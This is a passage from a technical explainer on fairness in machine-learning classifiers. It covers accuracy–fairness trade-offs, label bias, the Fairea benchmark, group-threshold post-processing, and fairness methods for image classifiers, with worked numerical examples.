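If everyone is approved at first, the only change that raises accuracy is to reject the 300 people in the first row. That corrects 165 errors and introduces 135 new ones, a net gain of 30 correct decisions. It also cuts group A's true positive rate from 100% to 36%, so equal opportunity requires group B's rate to fall to 36% too.

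Each one-point reduction in the true positive rate adds a net of about 0.5 correct decisions in group A. In group B it causes a net loss of at least 2.1, because even the least promising people there are mostly real positives. The loss is always more than four times the gain, so approving everyone remains the best option.

Pinzón and colleagues also show that a classifier with equal true positive rates can be more accurate than the best constant classifier whenever each group contains some people who are more likely than not to be positive and some who are less likely than not. If answering "no" for everyone is more accurate than answering "yes" for everyone, a developer can start with "no" and approve a few randomly chosen likely positives in each group, choosing the numbers so that true positive rates match. Each approval is more likely to be right than wrong, so accuracy rises above the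 constant classifier's. If "yes" is the better constant answer, the developer can start with "yes" and refuse a few unlikely positives in each group instead. This is impossible in the example because group B has no unlikely positives.

The condition is easy to meet, but it guarantees only some improvement over a constant classifier, and that improvement could be tiny. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. *On the Incompatibility of Accuracy and Equal Opportunity* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2024) later characterised when the two are compatible. The earlier paper left open whether the data sources that cause the conflict must themselves be unfair in some sense.

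### Why the best fair classifier may use some randomness

Randomness can improve a classifier's accuracy only when there is a fairness requirement. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, give an example that works out as follows for 800 people. Group A has 400 members who look identical to the classifier, and 300 of them are real positives. Group B has 200 members of one type, half of whom are real positives, and 200 of another type, none of whom are.

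A classifier without randomness must treat everyone in group A alike, so it selects either all of them or none. Demographic parity then requires the same choice for group B, and accuracy is 50% either way. If the classifier instead selects a random half of group A and everyone of the first type in group B, both selection rates are 50% and accuracy is 62.5%. Without a fairness requirement, the most accurate classifier reaches 75%.

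Agarwal and Deshpande prove that the best classifier under demographic parity always ranks the members of each group by their chance of being positive and accepts them from the top until it reaches a common selection rate. It needs to choose at random only when the cut-off falls among people with the same chance, which happens at most once per group. The same holds for equal true positive rates or equal false positive rates, except that the two groups may need different selection rates.

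A partly randomised model, by contrast, overrides decisions about people whom the model can tell apart. In the running example, the model's labels divide each group into only two levels, so many people are tied, and the best parity classifier refuses half of group 1's selected members by lottery. Its accuracy is still 73%, compared with 50% if a coin flip decided every case. A developer who has the underlying scores could do better than the lottery by refusing the lowest-scoring members first.

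A lottery can be a reasonable way to share something scarce. Pinzón and colleagues mention the US diversity visa programme and Beijing's lottery for car licence plates. Agarwal and Deshpande acknowledge the practical drawback that the same person could get a different answer by applying again.

### When the recorded labels are wrong

So far, a decision has counted as correct when it matches the record. Loan records show whether people repaid, but hiring records may show only whom a manager liked. Arrest records can also be biased, since groups that commit some crimes at similar rates are arrested for them at very different rates. A classifier that reproduces such records perfectly also reproduces their bias, and a fairer one loses measured accuracy whenever its decisions differ from them. *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) criticises researchers for acknowledging label bias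 when designing fair models but ignoring it when evaluating them.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that a fairness constraint can make a classifier more accurate on the true labels when the training labels are biased against one group. In an invented example that fits their assumptions, group 1 has 3,000 people and group 2 has 1,000. Half the people in each group are real positives, and the best possible classifier selects half of each group and classifies 80% of its members correctly. In the training data, half of group 2's real positives are labelled negative.

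Among the 500 people in group 2 whom the best classifier would select, 400 are real positives, but only 200 are recorded as positive. Most of the 500 therefore look like negatives, so a model that maximises accuracy on the record rejects the whole group. Equal opportunity prevents this because rejecting all of group 2 would mean rejecting all of group 1 as well, which would add far more recorded errors than it would remove. The most accurate model that meets this constraint on the biased record is the best classifier for the true labels.

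| | No constraint | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rates on the record (groups 1, 2) | 80%, 0% | 80%, 80% |
| Accuracy on recorded labels | 78.75% | 76.25% |
| Accuracy on true labels | 72.5% | 80% |

The constraint seems to cost 2.5 points of accuracy but actually gains 7.5.

Equal opportunity works here because the labelling errors affect real positives in group 2 at random. They reduce the number of recorded positives, but the best classifier still selects 80% of them. The mislabelled people count as negatives, however, which raises the classifier's false positive rate in group 2. In the recorded data that rate is 40%, compared with 20% in group 1, so equalized odds would rule the classifier out.

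Demographic parity fails under a different kind of bias that Blum and Stangl study, in which some of group 2's positives are missing from the data. If half of each group is positive in the population but half of group 2's positives are missing from the data, a perfect classifier selects half of group 1's records and a third of group 2's. It then violates parity on the training data, although it satisfies parity in the population.

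The proof requires strong assumptions. The true base rates must be equal, so even demographic parity would not force a loss of accuracy on the true labels. The best classifier must be equally accurate in both groups, its errors must be spread evenly, and the bias must mislabel real positives regardless of their features. The mislabelled group also cannot be too large. In the example, if group 2 made up more than three quarters of the population, the most accurate classifier that satisfied equal opportunity on the recorded labels would reject everyone. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends the result to arbitrary data distributions, but still requires that the most accurate classifier be fair to begin with.

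Experiments support the same conclusion, though the early ones assume much of it. In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick and colleagues varied the amount and type of bias in simulated data and found that fairer models were often more accurate on the unbiased labels. *How to be fair?* (2024) notes that they generated those labels by assuming that the groups are equal and satisfy demographic parity, which favors any model with equal selection rates. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* objected that it included no tests on real data.

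*ABCFair* (2024) tested several methods on a school performance dataset that has both a biased and an unbiased label for each student. All the models learned from the biased labels. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against those labels but more accurate when measured against the unbiased ones. The methods with the best results on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so ranking methods by the biased labels, as is usual, would have favoured the wrong ones. This is stronger evidence than simulation, but it comes from one dataset, and few others have both kinds of label.

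A record can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) gives the example of a decision-maker who wants people with the potential for a successful career but has data only on their university grades. In simulations, a fair method scored lower than an unconstrained one on the recorded outcome, but on the outcome that mattered, the two were about equally useful and the fair method discriminated much less.

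Dutta and colleagues take the labels as correct and suppose instead that the features are noisier for the disadvantaged group, as when a test measures its members' ability less reliably. They prove that any fair classifier that is less than optimal on the given data is both fair and as accurate as possible on some ideal population. This is weak support for any particular classifier, because the theorem does not show that the real population resembles the ideal one. Their practical suggestion, to collect more informative features about the disadvantaged group, does not depend on that resemblance. Such features can make the group's positives and negatives easier to separate, which reduces the accuracy lost to fairness on the existing labels too.

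Biased labels do not justify random guessing, because coin flips are unrelated to both the true labels and the recorded ones. In the example with 4,000 people, replacing half of the unconstrained model's decisions with coin flips would halve the gap in true positive rates, from 80 points to 40, but it would also lower accuracy on the true labels from 72.5% to 61.25%. The equal opportunity constraint closes the gap and raises that accuracy to 80%.

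## Testing fairness methods against a deliberately degraded model

A bias mitigation method may shrink the gap between groups only by making the model worse. To check for this, a tester can deliberately degrade the original model until its gap is just as small, then compare the accuracy of the two models. Hort, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea in *Fairea* (2021), and about half of the results in their first study were poor. Newer methods mostly pass, though the test is easier than it sounds.

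### How the benchmark works

Fairea starts from a model trained without any bias mitigation. The tester replaces a random 10% of its predictions with the majority label (the more common true label in the dataset), then 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, when every prediction is the same. The tester then plots each version's accuracy against its gap and joins the points to form a baseline. Because the replacement is random, the tester repeats it and averages the results. Chen and colleagues trained each original model 50 times and ran the replacement 50 times at every step.

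In the two-group example from earlier sections, 60% of people are real negatives, so the majority label is "no". The baseline ranges from the original model to a classifier that refuses everyone.

| Share replaced | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 76.4% | 72.3% | 68.2% | 64.1% | 60% |
| Selection gap (points) | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Each point of gap removed this way costs 0.82 points of accuracy. A useful method should cost less.

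Hort posted the study's code and raw results on GitHub, in the repository maxhort/Fairea. They cover replacing the model's predictions with 0, with 1, or with a random label. Using the majority label gives the most accurate baseline because that label is right most often.

A method's result is a point in one of five regions on the same graph. The last column gives an invented result for each region, using the baseline from the example.

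| Region | Accuracy | Gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Shrinks | 82% accuracy, 20-point gap |
| Good trade-off | Falls, but stays above the baseline | Shrinks | 75%, 10 points |
| Poor trade-off | Falls below the baseline | Shrinks | 65%, 10 points |
| Inverted trade-off | Rises | Grows | 82%, 30 points |
| Lose-lose | Falls | Grows | 75%, 30 points |

At a gap of 10 points, the baseline's accuracy is 68.2%, which is why 75% counts as good and 65% as poor.

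Fairea also gives each good trade-off a score. The tester draws one line from the method's point straight down to the baseline and another straight across to it, then measures the area between these lines and the baseline. For the method with 75% accuracy and a 10-point gap, the first line is 6.8 points long and the second 8.3, so the area is about 28. A method with the same gap and 71.6% accuracy is half as far above the baseline but scores about 7. The area ranks the methods correctly in this case but exaggerates the difference between them.

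### The first study

Hort and colleagues tested 12 widely studied methods and found that they performed poorly in 49% of cases. These comprised 15% where the trade-off was worse than the baseline and 34% where accuracy fell while bias grew. The study covered three types of model, each trained and tested on 50 random splits of the data. It compared accuracy with two measures of bias, the selection gap and the average odds difference, which averages the gaps in true positive and false positive rates.

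An ordinary fairness report would have exposed the 34%, because the gap had grown. The other 15% would have looked like successes that lost some accuracy, although overwriting predictions at random would have lost less. Finding these cases is the benchmark's main contribution. *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy* (2023), a later paper on automated model tuning, similarly reports that most existing techniques had a poor trade-off across several datasets, fairness measures and types of model.

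### A larger study of 17 methods

Chen and colleagues ran a much bigger test. They used 12 methods, three of them in two or three versions, for a total of 17. They applied these to eight tasks, each pairing one of five datasets with a protected attribute: sex or race for Adult and COMPAS, sex or age for German (1,000 credit records), age for Bank, and race for Mep (a US survey of medical care). For each task they trained seven models, including four neural networks. This gave 938 combinations of method, task and model, and they repeated each one 50 times.

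They first looked at performance and fairness separately, counting a change as significant if a statistical test found a difference between runs with and without the method. Performance fell significantly in 53% of scenarios on average across 11 performance measures. The figure ranged from 42% to 66% depending on the measure, and accuracy fell most often.

The 17 methods significantly improved fairness in only 46% of scenarios. They reduced the selection gap in 59%, the gap in true positive rates in 52%, the average odds difference in 50%, and the error-rate gap in 24%. Only seven methods improved fairness in more than half of their scenarios.

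When they combined the two in Fairea, 25% of cases were lose-lose. They suggest that many methods are designed around one fairness measure and can damage others. Reject option classification, for example, changes uncertain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group. The version tuned to the selection gap was lose-lose in 1.3% of cases when judged on that gap and accuracy, but in 22.6% when judged on the average odds difference and accuracy.

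### The case of Learning Fair Representations

Learning Fair Representations is a pre-processing method that converts each person's features into new ones that obscure which group the person belongs to. Of the 17 methods, it improved fairness most often, in 71% of scenarios. A developer who looked only at the usual gaps between groups would probably have chosen it.

It was also the worst at preserving performance, causing a significant drop with a large effect in 89% of scenarios. Reweighting, which only changes how much each training record counts, caused such a drop in 10%. The table gives each method's average rank among the 17 that Chen and colleagues tested, where lower is better.

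| Measure | Learning Fair Representations | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Selection gap | 2 | 5 |
| Average odds difference | 2 | 5 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 3 | 7 |
| Error-rate gap | 15 | 7 |
| Accuracy | 14 | 4 |
| Balanced accuracy | 16 | 7 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 16 | 6 |

The method had the best average rank on the first three measures and the worst on the error-rate gap, balanced accuracy and the Matthews coefficient. A constant classifier would produce much the same pattern. The ranks are a strong reason to suspect that some of the method's fairness gains came from lost information, although they cannot prove that it came close to guessing. Hiding a person's group can remove useful information because the features that reveal the group often help to predict the label too.

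The 89% figure shows how reliably performance fell rather than how far. Chen and colleagues called an effect large when the average moved by at least 0.8 standard deviations, which can be a small change on a big dataset because results barely vary between runs. In a later experiment on Adult, a logistic regression's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so a fall of a quarter of a point would have counted as large. The ranks are better evidence that performance fell further than under other methods.

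In Fairea's area scoring, Learning Fair Representations had the best result in 10% of scenarios, nearly all of them on the small German dataset. It was never the best on either Adult task.

Reweighting did much better on the benchmark, with a win-win in 27% of cases and a good trade-off in another 50%. The combined 77% was the highest of any method. Chen and colleagues credit this to reweighting leaving features and labels unchanged, so it adds no noise to the data. It was still lose-lose in 12% of cases. At the other extreme, one version of calibrated equalized odds post-processing, the method of Pleiss and colleagues, beat the baseline in only 13% of cases and was lose-lose in 68%.

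However, reweighting had the best result in only 13% of scenarios, compared with 30% for Fairway, which removes ambiguous training records and then searches for a model that balances fairness with performance. A developer who wants a method that usually works might choose reweighting, but one who can test several methods on their own data may find a better one.

### Why the error-rate gap has no baseline

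Fairea relies on the assumption that overwriting a model's predictions with a single label makes the model fairer as well as less accurate. This assumption fails for the error-rate gap, because a constant classifier's gap equals the difference in base rates, which is 20 points between men and women in the Adult dataset. As Chen and colleagues overwrote more predictions, accuracy fell and the gap widened. They left the measure out of the rest of the benchmark because there was no trade-off to plot.

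They also left out performance measures that concern only one label. A model that always predicts the majority label finds every member of that class, so judged on that label alone, it seems to become both better and fairer. That left three fairness measures and five performance measures, or 15 pairs.

Leaving the error-rate gap out of the test favours methods like Learning Fair Representations, whose worst fairness result was on that measure. Replacing predictions with fair coin flips would have allowed the test to include it, because coin flips shrink the error-rate gap along with the other gaps. That baseline would be easier to beat, because it would end at 50% accuracy.

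### How later methods score

Several teams have since used Fairea to evaluate new methods. *Towards Fair Machine Learning Software* (2023) used it to compare a method based on counterfactuals with five earlier ones on eight datasets. The highest published scores are now close to 100%.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAAT*, averaged the predicted probabilities of two models. They trained one in the usual way and the other after removing records until both groups had the same base rate. The combination beat the baseline in 92.2% of cases, compared with 80.0% for reweighting. It improved fairness significantly in 96.8% of scenarios but lowered performance in 44.8%, slightly more often than reweighting did.

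The paper gives inconsistent figures for some weaker methods. It reports Fairway's share of cases above the baseline as 69.8% in one place and 61.7% in another, and Fair-SMOTE's as 33.3% and 41.7%. The first figure in each pair also appears in a table of how often the methods improved fairness, so a copying error is likely. The figures for MAAT and reweighting are consistent.

Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *FITNESS*, changed some training records to remove the estimated causal effect of group membership on the label, using an automated search to decide how many to change. Their method beat the baseline in 96.72% of cases, against 91.28% for MAAT in the same test, but it significantly lowered performance in 26.67% of scenarios. MAAT's score is close to the one its developers reported, which helps confirm their result, though both teams used much the same data.

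The FITNESS search directly optimized accuracy, the F1 score (which combines precision and the true positive rate), the gap in true positive rates and the average odds difference. The scoring uses these four measures among others, so a high score is partly to be expected. When Xiao and colleagues gave fairness more weight in the search, the share of cases above the baseline rose until fairness and performance had roughly equal weight, then stopped improving.

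A third method, FairHOME, needs no retraining. For each person, it creates copies of the record with every other combination of sex, race or age found in the training data, has the model classify them all, and takes a majority vote. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Drives Fairness*, tested it on six datasets with four types of model, measuring gaps between subgroups such as black women and white men. They report that it had a better Fairea trade-off than all seven rival methods. On average, it reduced the gaps by 47.5%, while performance fell by 0.1% to 2.7%, depending on the measure.

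In one of their results, for logistic regression on Adult, the largest gap in true positive rates between subgroups fell from 32.2 points to 6.8, and balanced accuracy fell from 68.3% to 65.7%. A developer would have to overwrite 79% of predictions with "no" to get the same gap, which would lower balanced accuracy to about 54%. A general loss of performance therefore cannot explain most of this improvement.

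Some of the newest work does not use Fairea. *FairRF* (d'Aloisio and Moussa, 2026), which Hort co-authored, searched over the settings of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and over how many training records should have their group attribute flipped. The search produced a range of models for users to choose from. To compare FairRF with other methods, the team pooled all the results and counted how many from each method lay on the Pareto frontier.

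No method was best on every measure. Reweighting applied to logistic regression came first on the selection gap, and equalized odds post-processing applied to random forests came first on the average odds difference. FairRF produced many models on the frontier for all the fairness measures when performance was measured by accuracy or the Matthews coefficient.

Counting this way compares methods with one another, which Fairea's regions do not. But it does not screen out guessing, because a constant classifier has a selection gap of exactly zero and stays on the frontier unless a more accurate model also reaches zero. The comparison therefore still needs a degraded baseline or a minimum level of performance.

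FairRF's results include apparent gains in both accuracy and fairness. On the Adult dataset with race as the protected attribute, its models averaged 85.5% accuracy with a selection gap of 7.3 points, compared with 84.1% and 10.2 points for an ordinary random forest. The Matthews coefficient also rose, from 0.559 to 0.585, so the smaller gap did not come from guessing more often.

d'Aloisio and Moussa also report lower precision and recall (another name for the true positive rate), which might suggest hidden damage. The comparison may be faulty, though. In their results, recall for the ordinary models equals accuracy to three decimal places in every task. That happens when recall is averaged over the two labels in proportion to how common they are. FairRF's figures do not follow this pattern, so the two sets of numbers probably use different averages.

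### How much a pass is worth

*ABCFair* describes Fairea's baseline as the "worst possible" trade-off. A method that does worse than this baseline has a serious problem, but a method can beat it and still be bad, as a simple case of levelling down shows.

In the two-group example, turning a random quarter of group 1's positive labels into "no" closes the gap in true positive rates and leaves accuracy at 76.75%. The baseline is only 60% accurate when it closes that gap. The change also halves the selection gap to 12.5 points, where the baseline is 70.25% accurate, and reduces the average odds difference from 15 points to 2.5, where the baseline is about 63% accurate. Fairea would rate this as a good trade-off on all three measures, even though the change does nothing for group 2.

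The method passes because Fairea degrades predictions for both groups, which loses more accuracy than closing the gap by degrading only the better-off group's predictions. A tester could make the test stricter by adding this one-sided version as a second baseline, or by checking whether predictions for the worse-off group improved.

The score also depends on the performance measure. Xiao and colleagues cite a case in which Fair-SMOTE, a method that balances the training data by adding artificial records, cut the accuracy of a logistic regression on Adult from 83% to 73%. Labelling everyone low-income is 75.2% accurate, so the result is poor on accuracy no matter how small the gap becomes. It might look better on balanced accuracy, where the constant classifier scores only 50% and each additional high earner the model finds counts for more. In the study of 17 methods, the share of cases above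 the baseline ranged from 42% for accuracy paired with the average odds difference to 59% for balanced accuracy paired with the selection gap.

The balance of labels has a similar effect. Replacing a logistic regression with a constant classifier lowers accuracy by only about 2.7 points on Bank, so any method that loses three points must fail. On COMPAS it lowers accuracy by about 12.5 points, so a method that loses three points passes if it closes about a quarter of the gap. Chen and colleagues found that methods did worst on Bank and best on COMPAS, and they attribute this to the difficulty of learning from unbalanced data. Part of the difference may come from the test being harder to pass on Bank.

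Chance affects the scores as well. Each training run counts as a separate case, and the tester compares it with a baseline averaged over many runs. A method that does nothing would have accuracy slightly above the original average in about half the runs and slightly below it in the rest, and its gap would vary in the same way. If the two varied independently, about a quarter of cases would be win-win and another quarter lose-lose. Between 25% and 50% would beat the baseline, even though the method improved nothing. Reweighting's 77% is well above that range, while the 13% for the worst post-processing method suggests that it did harm.

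The problem is worst on small datasets, where chance can outweigh a method's real effect. The German dataset has 1,000 records, and a typical test set holds 300 of them. Over 20 random splits, d'Aloisio and Moussa found that the selection gap between men and women averaged 10.2 points for logistic regression, with a standard deviation of 5.9. On Adult, which has 45,222 records, the gap averaged 18.8 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.6. A single result on German is therefore weak evidence of whether a method has reduced the gap.

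The larger datasets also have limits, since Adult dates from 1994 and COMPAS comes from a single county. All the studies described in detail here use the same small collection of tabular datasets, so a method can become well suited to them without being useful elsewhere. Results vary widely even within this collection. One pre-processing method in the study of 17 methods had the best score in 77% of scenarios for COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute, but in none for Adult or German. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) warn in *BiMi Sheets* that a solution from one context may not suit another. Chen and colleagues wanted to test deployed systems but could not, because the companies and agencies that run them rarely release the code or training data.

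## Comparing fairness methods built on models of different accuracy

Fairea compares a method with a degraded copy of the model it started from. When two methods start from different models, Fairea cannot show which method is better, because the better result may come from the better starting model. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, designed an experiment that removes this advantage. They found that earlier researchers had compared methods that left gaps of different sizes between groups, and had built those methods on base models of different accuracy. After correcting both errors, they found that no method they tested beat one of the simplest approaches, which is to take the most accurate model available and set a separate threshold for each group.

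### Group thresholds and the size of the remaining gap

Moving a group's threshold traces a curve of true positive rate against false positive rate. Equalized odds requires both rates to be the same for all groups, so the groups must share one point, which cannot lie above any group's curve. When the curves differ, the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues reaches a shared point by choosing at random between two thresholds in some groups, which gives rates below those groups' own curves.

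In the earlier bell-curve example, scores separate positives from negatives by three standard deviations in group 1 and two in group 2. With the most accurate thresholds (88.7% accuracy), the groups' true positive rates differ by 9.2 percentage points, and so do their false positive rates. Group 2 has the lower ROC curve, so the most accurate way to satisfy equalized odds is to level group 1 down to the rates group 2 already has. Group 2 doesn't change, while group 1's accuracy falls from 93.3% to 84.1%. Replacing 21% of group 1's decisions with fair coin flips would produce the same rates.

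Few other methods close the gap completely, so Cruz and Hardt relax the requirement. For any two groups a and b,

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b) ≤ r, for y = 0 and y = 1

Setting r to 0 gives exact equalized odds, and setting it to 0.05 lets the rates differ between groups by up to five percentage points. In the example, raising r from 0 to 0.05 increases accuracy from 84.1% to 86.6%.

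Suppose a rival method is 86% accurate and leaves a five-point gap. It is 1.9 points more accurate than exact post-processing, which leaves no gap, but 0.6 points less accurate than post-processing that leaves the same five-point gap. Cruz and Hardt think comparisons between methods with different gaps were common because exact equality has a simple, fast solution, while popular software packages lacked the relaxed version, which allows a gap. They wrote the relaxed problem as a linear program, which a computer usually solves in a few seconds, and released the code.

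### Unprocessing: how to rank models A and B

The second error is harder to spot. Suppose model A uses the scores above with no fairness constraint. Model B comes from a fairness method, but its scores separate positives from negatives less well; the separation is 2.5 standard deviations in group 1 and 1.7 in group 2. Model A is 88.7% accurate with a 9.2-point gap, and model B is 80.7% accurate with a one-point gap. Neither model is better on both measures, so we can't rank them from these figures alone.

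Unprocessing makes fairness methods built on models of different accuracy comparable. The tester keeps B's scores but chooses new group thresholds for accuracy alone, with no limit on r. The result is an unconstrained version of B.

| Remaining gap | Accuracy with A's scores | Accuracy with B's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2 points (thresholds chosen for accuracy alone) | 88.7% (model A) | 84.8% (B after unprocessing) |
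| 5 points | 86.6% | 82.7% |
| 1 point | 84.6% | 80.7% (model B) |
| 0 points | 84.1% | 80.2% |

B's scores are 3.9 points less accurate than A's at every gap in the table. B's small gap came from its thresholds, and a developer could get the same gap from A's scores with fewer errors. A method that reaches a small gap with a weak model may only have moved along that model's curve, which lies entirely below a better model's curve.

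Cruz and Hardt show the same pattern in real data on household income. They chose one model for its accuracy and another for the best average of accuracy and fairness. As trained, neither model was better on both measures. After unprocessing, the first model was more accurate than the second. After post-processing, the first model matched or beat the second model's accuracy at every level of the fairness gap.

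Unprocessing hardly changes a model trained without a fairness constraint, because ordinary training tends to produce scores that are calibrated within each group, and for such scores the most accurate threshold is the same in every group. It changes models trained with a constraint a lot. After Cruz and Hardt unprocessed the constrained models on the income data, those models' results overlapped with the results of ordinary models.

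### The experiment with 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt used four standard types of model: logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. They also tested five fairness methods. Two of these, including Learning Fair Representations, change the data, and the other three change the training. They paired the methods with compatible models to get 20 combinations and trained each with 50 randomly chosen settings, for 1,000 models per scenario.

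Cruz and Hardt ran 11 scenarios on six datasets. Five datasets come from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, and hold between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each. Their tasks are to predict income, employment, commuting time, public health insurance and whether someone has moved house. They ran each of these tasks with four racial groups and again with only the two largest. The eleventh scenario used 49,075 records from a survey of medical care.

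For each scenario, they unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate one on validation data, ignoring fairness. They then post-processed that model to gaps spaced one percentage point apart and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on separate test data. The post-processed model matched or beat every other model at every gap, within 95% confidence intervals. As in the study of 17 methods, Learning Fair Representations reached small gaps but lost a lot of accuracy.

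The other fairness methods can still be useful. In three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been produced with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt conclude that those methods had produced better scores. They suggest that one reason is computing time, since some methods took 10 to 100 times as long to train as the ordinary model. A developer looking for the best scores should therefore include such models among the candidates, then set the thresholds.

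The evidence is also narrower than the number of models suggests. Ten of the 11 scenarios come from one survey in one year. When only two racial groups were compared, the most accurate model already had a gap below 10 points in four of the five census tasks, and below one point in two of those, which left little room for any method to improve on it. On the medical data, the confidence intervals were wide enough to hide a modest advantage for another method.

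### When good scores are not enough

Theory gives a reason to expect the result. Hardt and colleagues proved that if a score equals the true probability of a positive label given everything known about a person, then the best possible equalized-odds classifier needs only that score and the person's group. They also bounded the loss from using an imperfect score:

extra error ≤ 2√2 × d

Here d is the largest difference in true or false positive rate between the imperfect and ideal scores, across all groups and thresholds. If d is one percentage point, post-processing loses at most 2.8 points of accuracy. That bound is loose compared with the differences between competing methods, which are often only a point or two.

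*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs cases where post-processing fails badly. In one version, half of all people have a positive true label. Group membership matches the true label for 95% of people, and a yes-no feature matches it for 90%. The most accurate classifier ignores the feature and labels everyone in group 1 positive and everyone in group 2 negative. Its predictions contain only group membership, so post-processing can satisfy equalized odds only by guessing, which is 50% accurate. A classifier that used the feature instead would satisfy equalized odds and be 90% accurate.

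The failure disappears if the model outputs probabilities, which would be 99% or 68% in group 1, depending on the feature, and 32% or 1% in group 2. Thresholds of 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 2 then recover the feature and the 90% accuracy. But Woodworth and colleagues give a second example in which probabilities do not help, because the model may use only one input. The trained model uses group membership, so post-processing cannot recover the feature. Woodworth and colleagues recommend imposing the constraint during training and then post-processing on separate data.

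Cruz and Hardt saw no such failure in 11,000 models. They suspect that gradient boosting comes close to the ideal score on large tables of data, but acknowledge that this may not hold on smaller ones. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) cites a more general condition: post-processing can match fairness methods applied during training if the base model's scores are calibrated across a rich enough set of subgroups, not just the protected groups.

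### Results from 2025 and 2026

Several newer studies support group thresholds, including for other fairness measures. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) tried 10,000 pairs of thresholds for the two groups on a logistic regression for the Adult dataset. The best pairs gave a clearly better trade-off between accuracy and the selection gap than a method that builds fairness into training. The study picked these pairs on the test data, which makes their results look better than they should, though probably not by much with 40,222 records and only two thresholds to choose.

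*Where to Intervene?* (2026) trained models on artificial records designed to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Post-processing reduced gaps the most for a given level of performance, but the results depended on the method. Calibrated equalized odds, which did worst in the Fairea study of 17 methods, was the least consistent.

To achieve predictive parity between the sexes, *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* adjusted a logistic regression that predicted income in California. Averaged over 100 random splits, accuracy fell only from 81.90% to 81.67%. Parity was only approximate on new data because the scores were not perfectly calibrated on it.

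Combining approaches does not seem to help much. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained models under a fairness constraint until the gap fell to a set level, then post-processed them. The results were generally between those of the two approaches used alone.

The clearest challenge comes from *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* (Chai, Lu and Wang, 2026), which proves that some published frontiers, built by randomly flipping a model's final labels, are not the best available. Under a mild assumption, moving the thresholds as well gives higher accuracy for the same equalized-odds gap. This objection does not apply to Cruz and Hardt, who already move the thresholds. Another objection might apply to them: error rates differ between training and test data, so a solution achievable on one may not be achievable on the other. Chai and colleagues instead retrain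 the last layer of a neural network with a separate adjustment for each group, and report better trade-offs than post-processing on four benchmark datasets.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* shows that the effect of group thresholds depends heavily on the data used to set them. It applied group thresholds for demographic parity in eight evaluations. The selection gap shrank in nine of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 points, and grew in three of the four where it had been below five. Most of the failures with large initial gaps came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test set, for example, had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 test records raised the number of improvements from nine to 13.

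The remaining failure was a random forest that predicted students' results in mathematics. Its gap grew from 23.5 points to 36.3 because the study had set the thresholds on training records that the forest had memorised. With thresholds set on held-out records, the gap fell to 0.7 points. Cruz and Hardt avoided this problem by using validation data.

One of the study's lending results shows why the gap between groups can mislead when considered alone. The original model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest, and group thresholds brought that ratio to 0.97. But the new model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from under 4%, although only 20% actually defaulted. The study had also switched from ordinary thresholds to ones that maximise balanced accuracy, so some of the increase may come from that switch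 rather than from the fairness adjustment. Unprocessing the model for balanced accuracy would have separated the two effects, but the study did not run that comparison.

Some new papers still compare methods without checking the base models. On Adult, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* reports 83.3% accuracy for its own method and 80.3% for post-processing, with gaps of 2.3 and 2.1 points on its equalized-odds measure. The gaps are nearly equal, so the two methods are compared at about the same level of fairness. But the three-point lead in accuracy could come from the method or from better scores. To find out which, a tester would have to unprocess both models, and could also try group thresholds on the new method's scores.

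### Where group thresholds may not work

Cruz and Hardt measured only gaps in true and false positive rates, and they take no position on whether those are the right gaps to close. Group thresholds require knowing each person's group when the decision is made. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) says most of the post-processing methods it reviews require this, and *ABCFair* notes that collecting such data for every prediction is often infeasible. An organisation without this data may reasonably choose a method that is less accurate at the same gap. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, can instead infer a person's group from their other features and set thresholds for the inferred groups.

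The experiment did not cover images or text, where the methods may rank differently. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (2024) compared 13 methods on three benchmarks and found that changing the data or the training worked significantly better than post-processing. Deep networks for images often make almost no errors on their training data, so thresholds set on that data are unreliable for new images. OxonFair therefore sets them on held-out images.

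## Image classifiers whose gaps close because every group does worse

Like group thresholds, most other fairness methods work by correcting errors on the training data, so they can also fail when the network has already learned those images. On new images, these methods often still narrow the gap between groups, but by making the classifier less accurate for every group. Zietlow and colleagues documented this for photographs of faces in 2022, and studies of medical images have found similar results.

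### Seven fairness methods on CelebA

Zietlow and colleagues trained networks to recognise attributes such as eyeglasses, bangs and smiling in CelebA's photographs. They compared each of seven existing methods with an ordinary network of the same design. The two groups were the people CelebA's annotators had marked as male and everyone else. The table gives averages over 13 attributes whose labels are about equally reliable for both groups, with the ordinary network's figure before each arrow. For each attribute, "higher" and "lower" refer to the group with the higher or lower figure.

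| Method | Gap in true positive rates (points) | Higher group accuracy (%) | Lower group accuracy (%) | Lower group true positive rate (%) |
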